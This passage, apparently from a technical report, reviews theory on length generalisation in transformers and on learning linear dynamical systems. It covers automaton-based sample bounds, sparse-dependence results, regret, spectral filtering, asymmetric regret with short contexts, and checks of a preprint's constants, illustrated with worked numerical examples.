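The argument is that a fixed-precision transformer can change its internal state only a limited number of times. As it processes an input, it stores keys and values for each token and never removes them. Each stored number has only finitely many possible values, and because of rounding, after enough tokens of one kind, one more of that kind makes no difference. An equivalent automaton (a machine that moves between a finite number of states, one letter at a time) can therefore stay in its current state or move to a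 new one, but it can never return to a state it has left. Parity is outside this class because it needs an automaton that alternates between "odd" and "even" forever.

The researchers then combine student and teacher into one automaton, with a special state for when the two have disagreed. This automaton can't return to earlier states either. Let C be an upper bound on the number of times it can change state. If a string leads to disagreement, one can delete every letter that left the state unchanged. The remaining letters, of which there are at most C, cause the same state changes and so lead to the same disagreement. So if the two transformers agree on all strings up to length C, they agree on all strings.

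For example, suppose one transformer accepts strings that start with *a* and contain a *b* later, while a second also requires an *a* after that *b*. They disagree on *aaaaaaab*. Deleting six of the *a*s changes neither transformer's output, so they also disagree on *ab*.

Henry and colleagues derive two formulas for C and use whichever is smaller. One grows with |F|^(d+1), where |F| is the number of values a stored number can take and d is the width of an attention head. With 16-bit numbers and heads of width 64, this factor alone is about 10³¹³. The other doesn't depend on d, but it grows rapidly with vocabulary size and contains a constant that depends on precision. They say the formulas show how the required length grows but don't give usable numbers for real models.

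### Fewer samples of greater length

In practice nobody can train on every string up to length C. Henry and colleagues therefore consider N random strings of length up to K, with every letter equally likely. If the vocabulary has s letters and the combined automaton can still move on, at least one of the s letters makes it do so. The chance of a move at each step is therefore at least 1/s. After K letters, the chance that the automaton has reached a state it will never leave is at least

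a_C(K) = Pr(Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C),

which is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with a 1/s chance of success. Strings that get this far show how student and teacher will compare on much longer inputs. The proportion of errors on random strings of any length from K upwards is then, with high probability, at most

s/(s − 1) · B / (N · a_C(K)),

where B depends on the sizes of the two transformers, the precision and the required confidence. For a fixed error, the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/a_C(K).

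The table shows this for s = 2 and C = 10. It gives the number of samples and the total number of letters, both relative to the number of samples needed when K is very large.

| Training length K | a_C(K) | Relative number of samples | Relative number of letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 12 | 0.019 | 52 | 622 |
| 15 | 0.151 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 0.588 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 25 | 0.885 | 1.1 | 28 |
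| 40 | 0.9997 | 1.0 | 40 |

At length 10, only one string in 1,024 contains all ten moves. Going from length 10 to 20 cuts the number of samples needed about 600-fold and the total number of letters about 300-fold. Above a length of about 25, the total number of letters rises with length. Below length 10, a_C(K) is zero and there is no guarantee for any number of samples. These figures come from an upper bound on error, so a real learner may need less data. But for some tasks and input distributions, Henry and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same dependence on N and a_C(K).

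Adding attention heads that look only at the last W tokens gives the network some information about position but weakens the guarantee. In a network with L layers, the chance of a move at each step falls from 1/s to 1/s^(WL+1). For two letters, two layers and a window of two tokens, it falls from 1/2 to 1/32, and the formula for C becomes five times as large.

To test the predictions, the researchers used gradient-based training on three tasks: detecting blocks of *a*s and *b*s, checking whether every letter of an alphabet has occurred, and listing which letters have followed the current one. Tasks that need a larger teacher required longer strings and more of them. On all three tasks, longer strings reduced the number of samples needed. In the alphabet task with 15 equally likely letters, for example, the chance that a random string contains all of them is about three in a million at length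 15 and about 60% at length 50.

These experiments test the shape of the trade-off, not the value of C. The networks used 32-bit numbers, for which the calculated C would be enormous, yet they generalised after training on far shorter strings. Of the ten seeds per setting, Henry and colleagues kept only the runs with perfect training accuracy. This matches an assumption of the theorem, but the results don't show how often ordinary training would meet that assumption.

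The bound holds for two idealised learners. Empirical risk minimisation here means choosing any student that fits all the training examples. Guess and Check draws random weights until it finds a student that fits, which makes it more likely to choose functions that many weight settings produce. For Guess and Check, the number of samples in the bound grows roughly with the student's width times the teacher's width, instead of with the square of the student's width. If the student has width 1,000 and the teacher has width 10, the first term is 100 times smaller than the second.

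Guess and Check could not train a large network, because almost no random setting of the weights would fit the data. It may still resemble gradient descent in one respect, since there is evidence that functions that are hard for transformers to learn correspond to a small share of the possible weights. But Henry and colleagues cite a matrix problem on which gradient descent sometimes generalises better than Guess and Check. In their own experiments, the student's size made little difference, so even the milder dependence on size in the Guess and Check bound seems too pessimistic.

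### Tasks in which few tokens matter

Agreement on every string is a very strict requirement for a language model. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* notes that trained transformers can fail on unusual inputs even when they do well on typical ones, so it makes assumptions about the data and aims only for a small average error on long inputs.

The main assumption is that the answer depends on k tokens, which can be anywhere in the sequence, and that k doesn't grow with the length of the input. The paper's model draws the remaining tokens independently, as background noise. One example task is to match the last three tokens with an earlier run of the same three tokens and output the token that followed that run. Here k is seven, counting the last three tokens, the earlier three and the token that followed them.

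The paper proves that, for tasks of this kind, a simplified attention head trained on lengths between L/2 and L also has a small average error on longer inputs. The proof also assumes locality, which roughly means that the head combines only tokens within a limited distance of one another. This assumption is often false in practice. For example, when a model reverses a string of length L, the last output letter is 2L positions after the input letter it copies.

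Position coupling can remove this assumption. When the task is to reverse a string of length L, the input letters get the position numbers 1 to L and the output letters get L to 1, so each output letter has the same number as the input letter it copies. The theory explains why position coupling helps. It also fits the failures of parity scratchpads, where the model had trouble finding the right input bit.

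Sparse dependence is not necessary for length generalisation, however. Deciding whether a string has more *a*s than *b*s requires every token, yet this task has a C-RASP program and transformers generalise on it. Sparse dependence is also not sufficient if the model has no way to find the relevant tokens. When a model copies a string written with only two symbols, each output token depends on a single input token, but the transformers trained by Zhou and colleagues failed to generalise on this task.

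In experiments with artificial tasks, length generalisation improved steadily as the number of relevant tokens decreased. The paper also presents evidence that, on ordinary text, transformers which generalise to longer inputs predict accurately from a small number of past tokens. This is encouraging for next-token prediction in general, but less so when the answer depends on facts scattered over many pages.

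Ordinary position coupling requires a program that can assign the position numbers in advance. For some tasks, these numbers depend on the content of the input. In a list of variable assignments, for instance, the variable names determine which earlier line matters. The paper's predictive position coupling trains the transformer to predict the position numbers too. It led to substantial length generalisation on tasks that ordinary coupling can't handle, but the training examples still need to be labelled with the correct position numbers.

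The paper's theorem assumes a learner that minimises the exact average error over the distribution of training-length inputs. This learner in effect has unlimited data and always finds the best solution available to a simplified single attention head. Training a deep transformer by gradient descent uses only a finite sample, and the theorem doesn't show that it would find a comparable solution.

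## Online prediction and linear dynamical systems

In online prediction, the learner keeps learning as it works through one long sequence, whereas in the theorems about transformers it trains on short strings and stops learning before it is tested on longer ones. At step t, the online learner receives an input, predicts the output, sees the true output and incurs a loss, usually the squared error. It can then adjust its parameters before the next step. The data need not come from a fixed probability distribution. The guarantees hold for any sequence whose values stay within stated limits, even one that an adversary chooses to make the learner fail.

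### Regret

No learner can have a low total loss on every sequence. If the outputs are fair coin flips, every learner gets about half of them wrong. Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes a worse case, in which the learner guesses each bit by a deterministic rule and an adversary who knows the rule can make every guess wrong.

Researchers therefore compare the learner with a benchmark class of predictors. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed predictor in the class:

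regret(T) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} ℓ_t(learner) − min_{π in Π} Σ_{t=1}^{T} ℓ_t(π)

Here ℓ_t is the loss at step t and Π is the benchmark class, such as all linear predictors. The benchmark predictor is chosen in hindsight, using the whole sequence, but it stays the same at every step.

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average gap per step, regret(T)/T, goes to zero. For example, a regret of 3√T means an average gap of 0.03 after 10,000 steps and 0.003 after a million. With a regret of 0.03T, the gap stays at 0.03. Low regret doesn't guarantee good predictions. On coin flips, a learner can have almost no regret and still be wrong half the time, because the benchmark does no better.

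### Online gradient descent

The simplest algorithm with low regret is online gradient descent. After each loss, it moves the parameters w a short distance in the direction that would have reduced that loss fastest:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇ℓ_t(w_t)

Here η is the step size and ∇ℓ_t is the gradient of the loss. If a step takes w outside the allowed set of parameters, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest allowed point.

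This works if the loss is convex in w, which means that on a straight line between any two settings the loss never rises above the line joining its values at the two ends. Let w* be the best fixed setting in hindsight. By convexity, whenever w_t has a higher loss than w*, a small enough gradient step brings the parameters closer to w*. More exactly, each step changes the squared distance to w* by at most

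−2η(ℓ_t(w_t) − ℓ_t(w*)) + η²G²,

where G is the largest possible size of the gradient. The squared distance starts at no more than R², where R is the greatest distance between two allowed settings, and it can't fall below zero. Adding up all T steps therefore gives

regret(T) ≤ R²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

With η = R/(G√T), the bound is RG√T. The textbook uses steps that shrink over time, so the learner doesn't need to know T in advance, and proves a bound of 1.5RG√T. If the learner predicts numbers between 0 and 1 with a single constant, under squared loss, R = 1 and G = 2, so the textbook's bound is the 3√T in the example above.

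In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In 10,000 fair coin flips, every learner averages 5,000 correct guesses. But the more common side comes up about 5,040 times on average, so the best fixed guess in hindsight gets about 40 more right. This advantage grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of flips.

### A system with a fading memory

A linear dynamical system carries a hidden state from step to step and updates it with fixed matrices:

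h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t
y_t = C h_t + D x_t

The symbols mean the same as in Mamba's equations. The extra term, D x_t, lets the input affect the output without going through the state. Many versions also add noise to both equations. *Learning Linear Dynamical Systems via Spectral Filtering* (Hazan, Singh and Zhang, 2017) gives physical systems with friction or heat diffusion as natural examples.

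Suppose a room is h_t degrees warmer than the air outside at hour t, and it keeps 90% of this extra warmth each hour. If a heater adds x_t degrees, then h_t = 0.9h_{t−1} + x_t. Each degree the heater adds contributes 1 degree at first, 0.9 an hour later, 0.81 after two hours, and so on.

The same happens in general. Starting from a state of zero and substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives

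y_t = D x_t + CB x_t + CAB x_{t−1} + CA²B x_{t−2} + …

The output is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs so far. Apart from the D term, the weight on the input from i steps ago is CA^iB. If A is symmetric (unchanged when its rows and columns are swapped), a change of coordinates splits the state into separate components, each of which shrinks at a rate set by its own eigenvalue α. With one input and one output, the weight is a sum of terms of the form cbα^i, one for each component.

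An eigenvalue of 1 − d gives a memory of about 1/d steps, because (1 − d)^{1/d} is about 0.37 when d is small. With an eigenvalue of 0.999, an input's effect falls to 37% of its original size after 1,000 steps and to 1% after about 4,600. With an eigenvalue of exactly 1, the effect never fades and the component is a running total of its inputs. A marginally stable system may have eigenvalues of size up to and including 1. Hazan and colleagues exclude systems with larger eigenvalues, whose state can grow exponentially, because trying to predict them accurately would be futile.

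### Three ways to learn the system

If the system's matrices are known and the noise is Gaussian, the Kalman filter gives optimal predictions. The matrices are usually unknown, so the learner has to predict from inputs and outputs alone.

A learner could ignore the hidden state and learn a separate coefficient for each input in a fixed window of recent steps. The prediction is linear in these coefficients, so the squared loss is convex and online gradient descent applies. But Marsden and Hazan (2026) point out in *Universal Sequence Preconditioning* that a system whose largest eigenvalue is 1 − d needs about 1/d terms. If an eigenvalue is 1, no fixed window is long enough. With ten inputs and ten outputs, covering 4,600 steps takes 460,000 coefficients. Hazan and colleagues note that a short window cuts off the long-term effects, while a long one leads to overfitting.

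Using past outputs can shorten the window. In the heated room without noise, y_t = 0.9y_{t−1} + x_t exactly, so the last output replaces the whole earlier history, much as the previous correct answer does in the parity task. Using past outputs works even when an eigenvalue is 1, but the number needed can be as large as the dimension of the hidden state, which may be in the thousands and which the learner may not know.

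Fitting A, B and C directly may need fewer parameters, since a single number can describe a memory of 1,000 steps. But the loss is not convex in these matrices, because the weights CA^iB are products of them. Suppose that C and B are single numbers, c and b, and that their true product is 1. The settings c = b = 1 and c = b = −1 both predict perfectly. Halfway between them, at c = b = 0, the model always predicts zero, so the loss is higher than at either setting, which cannot happen with a convex loss.

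Powers of A create another difficulty. The weight on an input from 1,000 steps ago has a derivative with respect to α of about 368 at α = 0.999, but only about 0.04 at α = 0.99. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no information about such an old input until α is already close to 1.

Practitioners often use expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden states and the matrices, but it can stop at a poor solution. *A New Approach to Controlling Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) cites a proof by Hardt and others (2016) that gradient descent can learn unknown systems from random Gaussian inputs. Hazan and colleagues say this proof covers a restricted class, essentially systems with one input and one output. They also note that a learner could try every system on a fine grid and give more weight to those that have predicted well. This has low regret, but the grid contains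 exponentially many systems.

### Spectral filtering

Hazan and colleagues avoid the non-convex problem by letting the learner use a slightly larger class of predictors than the linear dynamical systems. The loss is convex over this class, which contains a close match for every system with a symmetric A. This is an example of improper learning, in which the learner may use predictors from outside the benchmark class.

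The learner starts from the last output, y_{t−1}, and predicts the change from it. In the change, the weight of a component on the input from i steps ago is proportional to

α^i − α^{i−1} = −(1 − α)α^{i−1}.

The factor 1 − α is small when the memory is long. When α = 1 it is zero, because the change in a running total depends only on the newest input. The last output therefore accounts for the components that never fade.

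What remains depends on the response vectors

μ(α) = (1 − α)(1, α, α², …, α^{T−1}).

There is one vector for each α between 0 and 1, but similar values of α give similar vectors. A few directions can therefore capture nearly all of them. To find these directions, one multiplies each vector by its own transpose, which gives a T-by-T matrix, and averages the results:

H = ∫₀¹ μ(α)μ(α)ᵀ dα

The filters φ₁, …, φ_k are the k eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues. On average over α, no other k directions approximate the response vectors better. This calculation is principal component analysis. The filters depend on T but not on the data, so the same ones work for every system in the class.

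At each step, the learner forms k weighted sums of the past inputs, using the entries of each filter as weights. It then predicts

ŷ_t = y_{t−1} + P x_t + Q x_{t−1} + Σ_{j=1}^{k} M_j (φ_j(1)x_{t−1} + φ_j(2)x_{t−2} + …).

The algorithm also rescales each weighted sum by the fourth root of the filter's eigenvalue. It learns the matrices P, Q and M_j by online gradient descent. The prediction is linear in all of them, so the squared loss is convex. With ten inputs, ten outputs and 25 filters, the M_j contain 2,500 coefficients, compared with 460,000 for the regression above.

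### The case T = 3

For three time steps, a person can check the method by hand. Numbering rows and columns from 0, the entries of H are

H_ij = ∫₀¹ (1 − α)²α^{i+j} dα = 2/((i + j + 1)(i + j + 2)(i + j + 3)).

The rows are therefore (1/3, 1/12, 1/30), (1/12, 1/30, 1/60) and (1/30, 1/60, 1/105). The table lists the three eigenvectors in order, each with the average squared error that remains when the learner uses the filters up to that row. This error is the sum of the eigenvalues of the unused filters.

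| Filter | Eigenvalue | Entries | Remaining average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | 0.3587 | 0.96, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.0175 |
| φ₂ | 0.0170 | −0.27, 0.78, 0.56 | 0.0004 |
| φ₃ | 0.0004 | −0.06, 0.57, −0.82 | 0 |

The first filter gives most weight to the newest of the three inputs, and the second compares it with the two older ones. For α = 0.5, the response vector is (0.5, 0.25, 0.125), and the best combination of the first two filters is about (0.501, 0.245, 0.133). The fit is worse for α = 0.9, where the response vector is (0.1, 0.09, 0.081) and the best combination is (0.099, 0.102, 0.063).

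Omitting one filter out of three is a small gain, but the eigenvalues also fall quickly for long sequences. When T is 1,000, Hazan and colleagues give the 27th eigenvalue as about 10⁻¹⁶.

### From a small average error to low regret

A guarantee needs a bound on the error at every α, not just on its average over α, because the true system might have the eigenvalue that the filters fit worst. Hazan and colleagues show that the squared error changes with α at a rate of at most 3. If it peaks at r, it must also be fairly large nearby, so its average is at least r²/6. The worst squared error is therefore at most the square root of six times the average. With two filters and T = 3, the squared error is at most 0.05 for every α.

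For general T, they combine this with a known result about matrices like H, whose entries depend only on i + j. The worst squared error with k filters is at most a constant times

c^(−k/log T) √(log T), with c > 3.4.

The error bound falls exponentially as the number of filters grows. Reducing it by a factor of ten takes about 13 extra filters when the sequence length T is 1,000, and only about 26 when T is a million.

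The learner's total loss can exceed the benchmark's because the filters don't match the best system exactly and because online gradient descent takes time to find good coefficients. With enough filters, the second effect dominates, and regret grows at most in proportion to √T log⁶T. The bound also depends on the sizes of the matrices and inputs, but not explicitly on the number of hidden dimensions. It applies to all sequences in which the inputs and the changes between successive outputs stay below fixed limits. Both the learner and the benchmark use the previous output, so the comparison is fair.

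This result gives a rate of growth but is useless as a numerical estimate. Even without the other factors, log⁶T/√T is about 7,000 when T is a million, and it doesn't fall below 1 until T is around 10²⁰.

Hazan and colleagues tested spectral filtering on a noisy system with eigenvalues of 0.999 and 0.5. Two standard methods, expectation–maximisation and subspace identification, settled on poor solutions, while spectral filtering with 25 filters learned to predict about as well as the best linear dynamical system. On a second system, with ten hidden dimensions, the standard methods consistently failed to converge. Spectral filtering was also over 1,000 times faster. The researchers chose these systems to be hard for the older methods, and they used a version of the algorithm that refits its coefficients to all past data, not the gradient version in the theorem.

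### Symmetric matrices and a known horizon

Marsden and Hazan compare the guarantees available for each method.

| Method | Covers eigenvalues of 1 | Independent of hidden dimension | Allows asymmetric A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting A, B and C | No | No | Yes |
| Regression on past inputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Regression on past inputs and outputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spectral filtering | Yes | Yes | No |

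The theorem for spectral filtering requires a symmetric A with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Negative eigenvalues are easy to add by giving the learner a second copy of the inputs with alternating signs. Longer cycles are harder to add because a symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues. With real eigenvalues, the effect of an input can fade, last or alternate in sign, but an effect that returns every seven days, for example, requires complex ones. The method did learn to predict a simulated pendulum, which is neither symmetric nor linear, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that result.

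*A Spectral Filtering Approach to Regret Analysis of Distributed Online Control* (2026) describes an earlier extension to more general systems, with a guarantee that depended on the hidden dimension. Marsden and Hazan remove this dependence, up to logarithmic factors, by preconditioning, which transforms the outputs to make them easier to learn. But the imaginary parts of the eigenvalues must still be at most of order 1/log T, which rules out a seven-day cycle on long sequences.

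The user must also choose the horizon T before the learner starts, because T determines the length of the filters. A filter of length 1,000 has no entry for an input from 1,001 steps ago, much as a learned table of 40 position vectors has none for position 41. Within the horizon, the learner uses the entire past, so its context is as long as the sequence. The regret bound alone therefore doesn't show that a short context is enough. To study whether it is, Marsden and colleagues use asymmetric regret, which lets the benchmark have a longer context than the learner.

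Hazan and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a learner that trains on N separate sequences and then stops learning. Its average loss approaches that of the best system at a rate of about 1/√N, to within a small error that more filters can reduce. But every sequence has length T, in training and afterwards, so the guarantee only covers generalisation to new sequences of the same length.

### Differences from language

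Linear dynamical systems are useful for studying sequence prediction because their eigenvalues determine how long each input affects the output. Researchers can lengthen this memory without changing anything else about the task, whereas no single number sets the length of memory in a language model. They can also calculate how much accuracy a predictor loses by ignoring inputs beyond a certain age.

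Linear dynamical systems differ from language mainly in that their inputs don't interact. The effect of two inputs together is the sum of their separate effects, whereas the word "not" can reverse the meaning of the words that follow it. For the same reason, these systems can't compute parity. A component with an eigenvalue of 1 can count the ones in a string exactly, but no linear function of that count gives its parity.

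A linear dynamical system also treats every input the same way. It can't store a passkey while discarding the filler around it, because the filler enters the state through the same matrix and fades at the same rates. Mamba's A_t depends on the current token, which lets the model keep some inputs for longer than others. Attention can look up a token by its content, which a linear dynamical system can't do because its output is a fixed weighted sum of past inputs.

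The outputs differ too. Spectral filtering adds a correction to the last output, which makes sense for a temperature but not for text, where the next word is not the previous word plus a small change. As Marsden and Hazan note, language models train on cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability the model gave to the correct token. One could represent each token as a list of numbers and apply spectral filtering anyway, but the regret bound would hold only relative to the best linear dynamical system, which would probably predict text badly.

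The online learner keeps adjusting its coefficients, whereas a language model usually has fixed weights when people use it. The regret bound doesn't cover a model with fixed weights, or one that continues from its own output.

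## Proofs that a short-context learner can match a long-context one

Spectral filtering, as Hazan and colleagues designed it, uses the whole past for each prediction. Marsden and colleagues limit it to a short window of recent steps. They prove that, on many linear dynamical systems, it still predicts almost as well as the best predictor of the same kind that uses the whole past. This works because the last one or two outputs already contain most of the effect of the inputs that the window leaves out.

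### Asymmetric regret

Ordinary regret compares a learner with predictors that have the same information. Asymmetric regret gives the benchmark a longer context. If the learner uses the last L steps and the benchmark uses the last L′, with L′ greater than L, then

asymmetric regret(T) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} ℓ_t(learner) − min_{π in Π(L′)} Σ_{t=1}^{T} ℓ_t(π),

where Π(L′) is the class of predictors with context L′. In the main theorems L′ = T, so the benchmark uses everything.

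It helps to split this quantity in two:

learning cost = learner's loss − loss of the best predictor with context L
context cost = loss of the best predictor with context L − loss of the best with context L′

Asymmetric regret has two parts. The first is the learner's ordinary regret against the best short-context predictor, which online gradient descent keeps to about √T. The second is the gap between the best short-context predictor and the best long-context one. This gap depends only on the data and the class of predictors, so no learning algorithm can reduce it. In the parity stream from the beginning of this report, a predictor with only the last ten bits makes about T/2 mistakes and one with the whole past makes none, so the gap is about T/2 and the asymmetric regret grows linearly with T. A useful theorem therefore has to show that the gap is small.

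### The learner and the conditions of the theorem

The user chooses a number q between 0 and 1 and sets the context to L = T^q. With T = 16,384 and q = 1/2, the context is 128 steps. At each step the learner predicts

ŷ_t = y_{t−1} + (spectral filters applied to the last L inputs),

treating every older input as zero. It adjusts the coefficients of the filters by online gradient descent. A second version of the algorithm uses two autoregressive terms and replaces y_{t−1} with 2y_{t−1} − y_{t−2}, which extends the straight line through the last two outputs by one step.

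For both versions, Marsden and colleagues prove that asymmetric regret grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Besides the usual limits on the sizes of the inputs and matrices, the theorem has three conditions:

- The outputs come exactly from a linear dynamical system, with no noise.
- The inputs are well conditioned, which means that they vary enough in every direction for the data to determine the coefficients.
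- The matrix A is symmetric, and its eigenvalues lie in certain parts of the interval from 0 to 1.

With one autoregressive term, eigenvalues are permitted up to 1 − log T/(8T^q) and from 1 − 1/(2T^{5/4}) to 1. With two terms, the upper range starts lower, at 1 − 1/(2T^{1/4}). For T = 16,384 and a context of 128, one term permits eigenvalues up to 0.9905 and from 0.999997 to 1. With two terms, all eigenvalues up to 1 are permitted, because the upper range starts at 0.956 and overlaps the lower one.

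### A worked example

One example is a system with a single hidden component, h_t = αh_{t−1} + x_t, and output y_t = h_t. The input is 1 at every step, the horizon is 16,384 and the context is 128. The output is 1 + α + α² + …, with one term for each input so far. The context covers only the terms from the 128 most recent inputs.

A predictor that uses only these inputs, with the correct weights, misses

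α^128 + α^129 + … = (α^128 − α^T)/(1 − α).

If the learner starts from the previous output instead, the missing part is about 1 − α times as large, for the same reason as in ordinary spectral filtering. Extending the line through the last two outputs multiplies the missing part by 1 − α again. The table gives its size near the end of the sequence.

| Eigenvalue | No autoregressive term | One | Two |
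|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00001 | 0.000002 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.999 | 880 | 0.88 | 0.0009 |
| 0.999999 | 16,123 | 0.016 | 0.00000002 |

The proof requires the part missing from the prediction to be at most about T^{−1/4}, which is 0.09 here. If an input retains 0.9 of its effect at each step, the window alone is enough, since almost nothing remains of the input after 128 steps. At 0.999999, the window alone misses nearly the whole output, but adding one past output corrects this because the old inputs have hardly faded since the previous step. At 0.999, adding one past output still leaves an error ten times too large. An input from 128 steps ago retains 88% of its effect, but over the full sequence the old inputs fade completely, and the predictor has to account for that fading without access to them.

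The difficult eigenvalues are therefore those whose memory is longer than the window but fades noticeably within the horizon. In this example, one autoregressive term leaves too large an error for eigenvalues between about 0.981 and 0.999994.

A constant input makes the missing part as large as possible, because all the old contributions have the same sign. However, a learner could easily make up for this constant error by giving the recent inputs too much weight, which would stop working if the input changed. Suppose the input is 1 for thousands of steps and then 0 for the last 128. The window contains only zeros, so a predictor without autoregressive terms outputs 0 whatever its coefficients, while the true output at α = 0.999 is about 880. A predictor that starts from the previous output is wrong by only 0.88.

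### The three steps of the proof

The proof first shows that online gradient descent keeps regret to about √T, as in ordinary spectral filtering. It then shows that the benchmark, the best long-context predictor, has in effect recovered the system, which Marsden and colleagues summarise as "minimization is recovery". In a system without noise, the correct coefficients predict almost perfectly when applied to the whole past. If the inputs are also well conditioned, any other coefficients with such a low loss must be close to the correct ones.

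The rest of the proof shortens the context of these coefficients from T steps to L and bounds the resulting error. If the shorter context changes each prediction by at most T^{−1/4}, it adds at most T^{−1/2} to the squared error at each step and √T over the whole sequence. In the example, √T is 128, an average of 0.008 per step. The eigenvalue ranges keep the change in each prediction this small.

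Without noise, the recovery step seems unnecessary. Squared loss is never negative, so the asymmetric regret can't exceed the learner's own total loss. With a short context, the correct coefficients incur a total loss of at most about √T, and online gradient descent incurs at most about √T more than that. This argument gives the same rate without requiring well-conditioned inputs. It also shows that the theorem is about absolute accuracy, since low regret against a benchmark with almost no loss means that the learner itself predicts well.

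### Checking the constants

In the preprint of November 2024, the constants in the theorem and its proof don't quite match. Take the largest eigenvalue in the lower range, 1 − log T/(8L). After L steps, the fraction of an input that remains is

(1 − log T/(8L))^L ≈ e^{−(log T)/8} = T^{−1/8}.

With one autoregressive term, the missing part is also about this size, but the proof requires T^{−1/4}. In the worked example, the missing part at this edge is 0.30 instead of the required 0.09.

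Replacing the 8 with a 4 fixes the problem by narrowing the range. This gives the required T^{−1/4} and lowers the top of the range in the example from 0.9905 to about 0.981. One of the lemmas behind the theorem uses log T/(2(L − 2)), which is stricter than necessary and puts the top of the range at 0.961, where the missing part is only 0.007. Even with the range as stated, the total squared error from shortening the context is about T^{3/4}, so the average error per step still goes to zero, but more slowly than the theorem claims.

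There is also a small error in the claim that two autoregressive terms cover every eigenvalue from 0 to 1 when q is at least 1/3. The argument compares log T/(8T^q) with 1/T^{1/4}, but the theorem's upper range has 1/(2T^{1/4}). With the factor of 2 included, the two ranges don't meet at q = 1/3 when T is between about 1,700 and 76 million. For T = 16,384, they leave out eigenvalues between 0.952 and 0.956.

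This gap is in the stated ranges and not in the method. With two autoregressive terms, the missing part in the worked example is at most

(1 − α)α^{L−2},

and for a context of 128 this never exceeds 0.003 at any eigenvalue from 0 to 1. A large 1 − α means that old inputs have faded away, while a small one makes the first factor small. By the same formula, a context of only six steps keeps the missing part below 0.09 over a horizon of 16,384. The two past outputs carry so much of the history that the length of the input window hardly matters.

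### Learning with a short context and predicting with a long one

The term "length generalisation" is used for three different questions. The theorem answers the second, which is whether a learner with a short context can compete with a predictor that has a long one. The learner's context is fixed at L steps.

However, Marsden and colleagues describe length generalisation in their lay summary of the paper as the ability to use longer histories than those in the training data. This is closer to the first question, whether a model trained on short inputs works on long ones. A theorem about that would bound the loss when a learner fits its coefficients using the last L inputs, then applies the same coefficients to a longer history.

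The proof starts with coefficients that are right for the whole past and shows that they still work when the context shrinks. Coefficients that work with a short context need not work with a long one, because data from a short window may not determine them. The three filters for T = 3 from the previous section illustrate this. Adding 0.10 to the first filter's coefficient, 0.56 to the second's and −0.82 to the third's increases the weight on the oldest input by 1 but leaves the weights on the two newest unchanged, apart from rounding. A learner with a context of two steps can't detect the difference, but it would affect the learner's predictions once it used all three inputs.

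Using fewer filters removes this freedom. With only the first two filters, the weights on the two newest inputs fix both coefficients, and these imply a weight for the third input. If α = 0.5, the implied weight is 0.136 and the correct one is 0.125. If α = 0.9, the implied weight is 0.055 and the correct one is 0.081. So the filters extend a short memory to a longer one well when α = 0.5 and poorly when α = 0.9. The missing step is therefore a version of "minimization is recovery" for the short context, which would prove that coefficients with low loss on the last L inputs must be close to the correct ones for the whole past. The proof would need enough variation in the inputs, and filters that remain clearly different when cut to their first L entries.

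The longer history may add little in this setting, because more inputs can't improve the predictions much if two past outputs and a short window already make them almost perfect. The first question matters more for tasks like finding a passkey, where the recent past contains no information about the answer.

### Noise

The noise-free theorem doesn't account for the prediction error that autoregressive terms add when outputs are measured with noise. Suppose each observed output includes an independent measurement error with variance 1. A predictor that knows the true system and uses all past inputs but no past outputs has an expected squared error of 1, because the new measurement error is unpredictable. Starting from y_{t−1} adds the previous measurement error, which raises the expected squared error to 2. Starting from 2y_{t−1} − y_{t−2} raises it to 1 + 4 + 1 = 6.

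Noise that enters the hidden state has a different effect because it changes later outputs but never appears in the inputs. The table gives the expected squared error of predictors with the full context and correct weights for each kind of noise, with α = 0.999 and noise variance 1.

| Autoregressive terms | Measurement noise | Noise in the state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 500 |
| One | 2 | 1.0 |
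| Two | 6 | 2.0 |

When there is noise in the state, past outputs are essential because they are the only record of earlier disturbances. Two terms still do worse than one. The best choice of terms therefore depends on both the kind of noise and the eigenvalues. A fixed pair of terms that solves the context problem may increase the error from noise.

Asymmetric regret would not show this extra loss if the benchmark used the same autoregressive terms, since both predictors would incur it. A comparison with a Kalman filter, which weights past outputs by how noisy they are, would show it. Noise also undermines the proof. The benchmark's loss is no longer near zero, so the shortcut through the learner's own loss fails, and the coefficients with the lowest loss may differ from those of the true system.

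### When predictions replace the true outputs

The learner also needs to receive the true output after every prediction. If a predictor with one autoregressive term continues from its own output instead, its errors add up. In the example at α = 0.999, an error of 0.88 per step grows to 88 after 100 steps and to 880 after 1,000, and 880 is as large as the error without any autoregressive term.

With two terms, errors grow as the square of the number of steps, because an error also changes the slope of the line the predictor extends. The error of 0.0009 grows to about 4.5 after 100 steps and 440 after 1,000. By 2,000 steps, the two-term predictor is as far off as the one-term predictor, though it started a thousand times more accurate. A guarantee for generated sequences would need the learned predictor to be stable when it runs on its own output, which a bound on one-step errors doesn't ensure.

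### From differencing to Chebyshev polynomials

Predicting the change in a series instead of its value is an old technique called differencing, which Box and Jenkins introduced in the 1970s. Marsden and Hazan generalise it in their method, Universal Sequence Preconditioning. Instead of y_t − y_{t−1}, the learner predicts a combination of the current output and the last n:

z_t = y_t + c_1 y_{t−1} + … + c_n y_{t−n}.

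The coefficients c_1, …, c_n are fixed in advance. The learner predicts z_t, then subtracts the terms with past outputs, which it can compute, to get a prediction of y_t.

For i ≥ n, the factor α^i in the weight of an input from i steps ago becomes, in z_t,

α^i + c_1 α^{i−1} + … + c_n α^{i−n} = α^{i−n} p(α), where p(α) = α^n + c_1 α^{n−1} + … + c_n.

All the old inputs are therefore multiplied by the same number, p(α). Differencing once gives p(α) = α − 1, and differencing twice gives (α − 1)², the factor in the worked example. The best polynomial depends on the system. A user who knew all the eigenvalues could remove the old inputs entirely with a polynomial that is zero at each of them, but that polynomial would need as many terms as the system has hidden dimensions.

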